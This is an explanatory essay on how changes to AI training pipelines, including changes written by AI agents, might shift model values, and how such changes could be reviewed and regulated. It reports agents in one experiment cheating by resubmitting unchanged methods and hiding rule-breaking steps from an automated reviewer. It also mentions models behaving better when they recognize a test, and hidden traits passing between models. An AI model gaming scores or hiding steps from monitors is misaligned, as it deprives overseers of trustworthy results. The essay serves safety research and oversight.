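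Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some alterations to a model cannot be found by testing it. Their proof concerns deliberately hidden alterations, so it doesn't imply that the accidental effects of an efficiency change are equally hard to find.

### What a proof would need

Differential privacy and proofs of unchanged outputs limit changes to every property of the model at once, so they don't require a definition of values, but they also can't certify a large change. A new optimizer that left the probability of every set of models almost the same would produce almost the same models. A proof for an optimizer that produces different models has to specify which properties matter and let the others vary.

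The developer therefore needs a formal property, $P$, that stands for the values in question. The developer would then have to prove that if models from the old pipeline have $P$, so do models from the new one, either for every seed or equally often over many seeds. Some properties are easy to define, such as refusing each request on a fixed list. Honesty is much harder, because the definition would have to compare the model's statements with what it represents as true, in every situation. A proof would also cover only what $P$ specifies, so if $P$ left out flattery, the proof could hold for a model as sycophantic as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

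The developer also needs a theory that predicts, from the data and the training procedure, how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. Traditional theories of generalization only put a ceiling on the error a model will make on new examples of the same kind as its training data. According to *Tuning without Peeking* (2025), the classical versions fail for large language models, and researchers now rely on other approaches, such as measuring how far a model can be compressed or how stable the training algorithm is.

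Even a perfect bound of this kind wouldn't prove value neutrality, because the 100 BERT models from D'Amour's team would count as equally good under it despite their different gender associations.

Gronich and Vardi's margin theorems come closer to what a proof would need, because they concern which solution an optimizer tends to reach. But a proof would also have to show what the resulting weights make the model do. This was easy in the four-cue example, which specified what each cue meant. For a language model, a proof would have to establish both what the cues mean and which ones the model follows.

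## How should changes be reviewed when AI systems write them?

Developers must decide which changes to adopt even when no proof covers them, and AI systems now write many of those changes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up.

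In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two of the company's caveats: there is no standard method, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The estimate also covers all kinds of research and engineering, so it doesn't show how many training changes Claude wrote.

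People can't closely review all the changes that AI systems write. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects. The company's tests on past changes found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. But a reviewer looking for defects has no reason to flag a new optimizer that works as intended, even if it changes the model's values.

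Monitoring the agents has a similar gap. A monitor can stop an agent that tries to do something dangerous, but adjusting a number in a data mixture looks like ordinary work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions.

### What an automated search leaves out

AutoResearch is a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tries to improve a training script. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The AutoResearch Moment*, describe how it works:

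1. A person writes the agent's instructions.
2. The agent edits the script.
3. The software trains a small model for five minutes and scores it.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another.

At five minutes each, an agent can test nearly 100 edits overnight. The score is the number of bits per byte on text that the model hasn't seen:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

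The score is the ordinary pretraining loss, converted so that developers can compare models that split text into tokens differently. A search that keeps only edits that lower this score would keep one that lowered it from 1.000 to 0.998 even if the edit made the model less honest, and would discard one that raised it to 1.001 even if the edit made the model more honest.

He and colleagues warn that an overnight search could make a model worse in other languages or dialects, without anyone noticing, in exchange for a small gain on a narrow score. They want a person to specify which regressions are unacceptable before the search begins. That is harder to do for values, because a model trained for five minutes is probably too weak to have values worth measuring.

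Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested a search with a much broader score. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

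$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents then tried to maximize the geometric mean of three to five of these numbers. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't score well by neglecting one of them.

The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, so an automated search can improve a model's behaviour when someone has chosen good tests. But the agents worked on one problem at a time, and the score for a method that reduced deception didn't measure whether it had also made the model more sycophantic.

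The team also rejected methods that damaged general capability, but only if the new model's 95% confidence interval on a benchmark fell entirely below the original model's. More damage would go undetected on a small or noisy benchmark because the confidence intervals would be wider. An equivalence test would avoid this problem.

The team detected cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others hid a rule-breaking step, such as using benchmark data, from the automated reviewer.

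### Sorting changes by their guarantee

The stated purpose of a change is a poor guide to how closely to review it. "Makes training cheaper" could describe a faster GPU program, a new optimizer, a smaller dataset or a distilled model. The number of lines changed doesn't help much either. An agent could rewrite a thousand lines of GPU code without altering any of the model's weights, while changing one number in a data mixture could shift the model's stances.

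A developer could instead sort changes by the guarantee they carry.

| Tier | Guarantee | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Training gives the same weights, bit for bit | Compare the weights automatically |
| Equivalent | Updates are the same in exact arithmetic, or have the same probabilities | Check the proof and the code, and test for biased rounding |
| Unproven | None | Test the values of the trained models |

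Every change would count as unproven until someone other than its author had checked its guarantee. This independent check matters more when the author is an AI system that earns a higher score for faster code. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a separate monitor compared each method's written description with its code and rejected the method if the two differed or the description left out something important. A developer could use a similar check to catch changes with misleading labels.

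Suppose an agent speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, and claims the results are bitwise identical. A short deterministic run with each version will show whether the weights match. The runs should include input sizes the agent hasn't seen, because the new kernel may be correct only for the sizes the agent expected. If every bit matches, the developer can adopt the kernel without testing the model's values. Otherwise, the kernel needs a proof of equivalence and a test for biased rounding.

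Reaching the same loss in half the time doesn't show that a new optimizer leaves a model's values unchanged. Comparing small models trained with the old and new optimizers may reveal a harmful effect, but the developer still has to test the large model before release.

A reweighted corpus is also unproven, but before anyone trains on it, reviewers can list which sources have grown or shrunk, what stances those sources take, and how much they discuss AI. They should also look for small groups of examples that show which motive should take priority, like the 2% that reversed the model's choices in the shipping game.

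A distilled model is unproven too, however clean its training data is, so reviewers have to test the student itself. If an AI agent writes the training data for its successor, the agent is also the teacher. Hidden traits seem to pass most easily between models that share a starting point, so an agent could pass on its own traits even if neither it nor anyone else intended this. Chen and colleagues banned their agents from training models on outputs from the agents themselves or from stronger models. They wanted to ensure that any improvement came from the method, but the ban would also limit the transfer of hidden traits.

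### Reviewing every change, or only the finished model

Reviewers should treat a change to training as if it affects the model's values until it is shown not to. Altering a single bit of one starting weight can change many of a small model's answers, and software that is supposed to preserve training sometimes contains silent bugs. But a change that leaves every weight identical can't have altered the model's values, and reviewing it as though it had would take time away from changes that might have.

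Another option is to review only the finished model, because values belong to models, not to lines of code. This has strong advantages. The developer has to test the finished model anyway, and those tests cover every change at once, including changes that are harmful only in combination. OpenAI thought such a combination might have made its GPT-4o update sycophantic. Reviewers also can't tell from the code which of several possible models a particular run will produce.

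Tests of a finished model can miss rare behaviour and values that nobody thought to measure, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Reviewing the training changes provides some separate evidence. If tests miss 20% of models with bad values and a review of the changes misses 50%, the two together miss 10%, provided their mistakes are independent. Testers can also use a record of the changes to decide where to look. Without it, a developer who finds that a new model lies more often may have to search through hundreds of edits for the cause.

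Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. The argument relies on tests of the models, experience with earlier models, and the claim that these models' training processes were somewhat unlikely to produce such misalignment. Experience with earlier models becomes weaker evidence as the training process changes, so Anthropic has a reason to track those changes.

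A third position is that reviewing every change takes more resources than the risk warrants. Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety work in a sample week in July, and compute used to check harmless changes isn't available for other safety research. Nobody has shown that an efficiency change alone gave a frontier model dangerous values, so fully testing every change would be hard to justify.

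Sorting changes into tiers keeps many reviews cheap, and developers can test unproven changes together. Even testing a change separately can cost less than the change saves. Suppose a new optimizer would save 20% of the $2.75 million cost of the large Olmo model, or $550,000. Training 29 small models with each optimizer, at a thousandth of the full cost per model, would cost about $160,000. The developer would pay this once and could save money on every later run, though the small-model results might not carry over to large models.

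### How small changes add up

An automated search can make many small changes that each pass a test but add up to a large one. Suppose it keeps 100 edits, and each changes how often the model flatters users by 0.4 percentage points. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel, but if every edit increases flattery, the total increase is 40 points. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if flattering answers score slightly better in the search.

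Each of these edits would fall within a margin of one point. To keep their total below one point, each edit would need a margin of 0.01 points, and testing each one would then take about 100 million answers per model instead of about 10,300.

Comparing the model after all 100 edits with a fixed reference model from before the edits takes far fewer answers, only the original 10,300 from each model. The developer should also keep the same reference for several releases. If each release has to match only the one before it, the model's values can drift a long way without any release failing a test.

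### What developers and regulators do now

Developers commonly compare a new model with earlier ones in its system card, a document about its abilities and risks. These comparisons can show that behaviour has changed, but not which change to training caused it. In its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to two earlier models in resisting malicious attacks during agent tasks. It also found some regressions in responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, and said it was working on them in training for future models.

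Outside reviewers have had limited access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on much more internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

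According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Changes to training methods and data may therefore account for much of it.

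The public can't check which changes these were. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster and so increase the risks.

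Developers could publish summary figures without revealing their methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far companies have automated AI research and whether oversight is keeping pace. Another useful metric would be the share of unproven changes that a person reviewed.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on legal duties as a provider if, as a rule of thumb, the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's values. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples uses far less compute than this threshold, yet it can determine which motive the model acts on. IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds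 for the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would be given incentives to move resources into applications or safety research.

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Under an international guideline called ICH Q5E, a company that changes how it makes a biological medicine has to compare the product before and after the change. The two versions must be highly similar but don't have to be identical, and the company has to show that any differences won't make the medicine less safe or effective. If laboratory tests aren't enough to show this, the company may need to run studies in animals or patients. As with the tiers, the company has to show how the change affected the product even if it had a good reason for making the change.

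The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Drug makers know many of the properties they need to measure and have established tests for them, but nobody has a complete list of a model's values. A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, which a medicine can't do. Drug makers can compare several batches from each process, while the developer of a frontier model usually has only one training run to examine.
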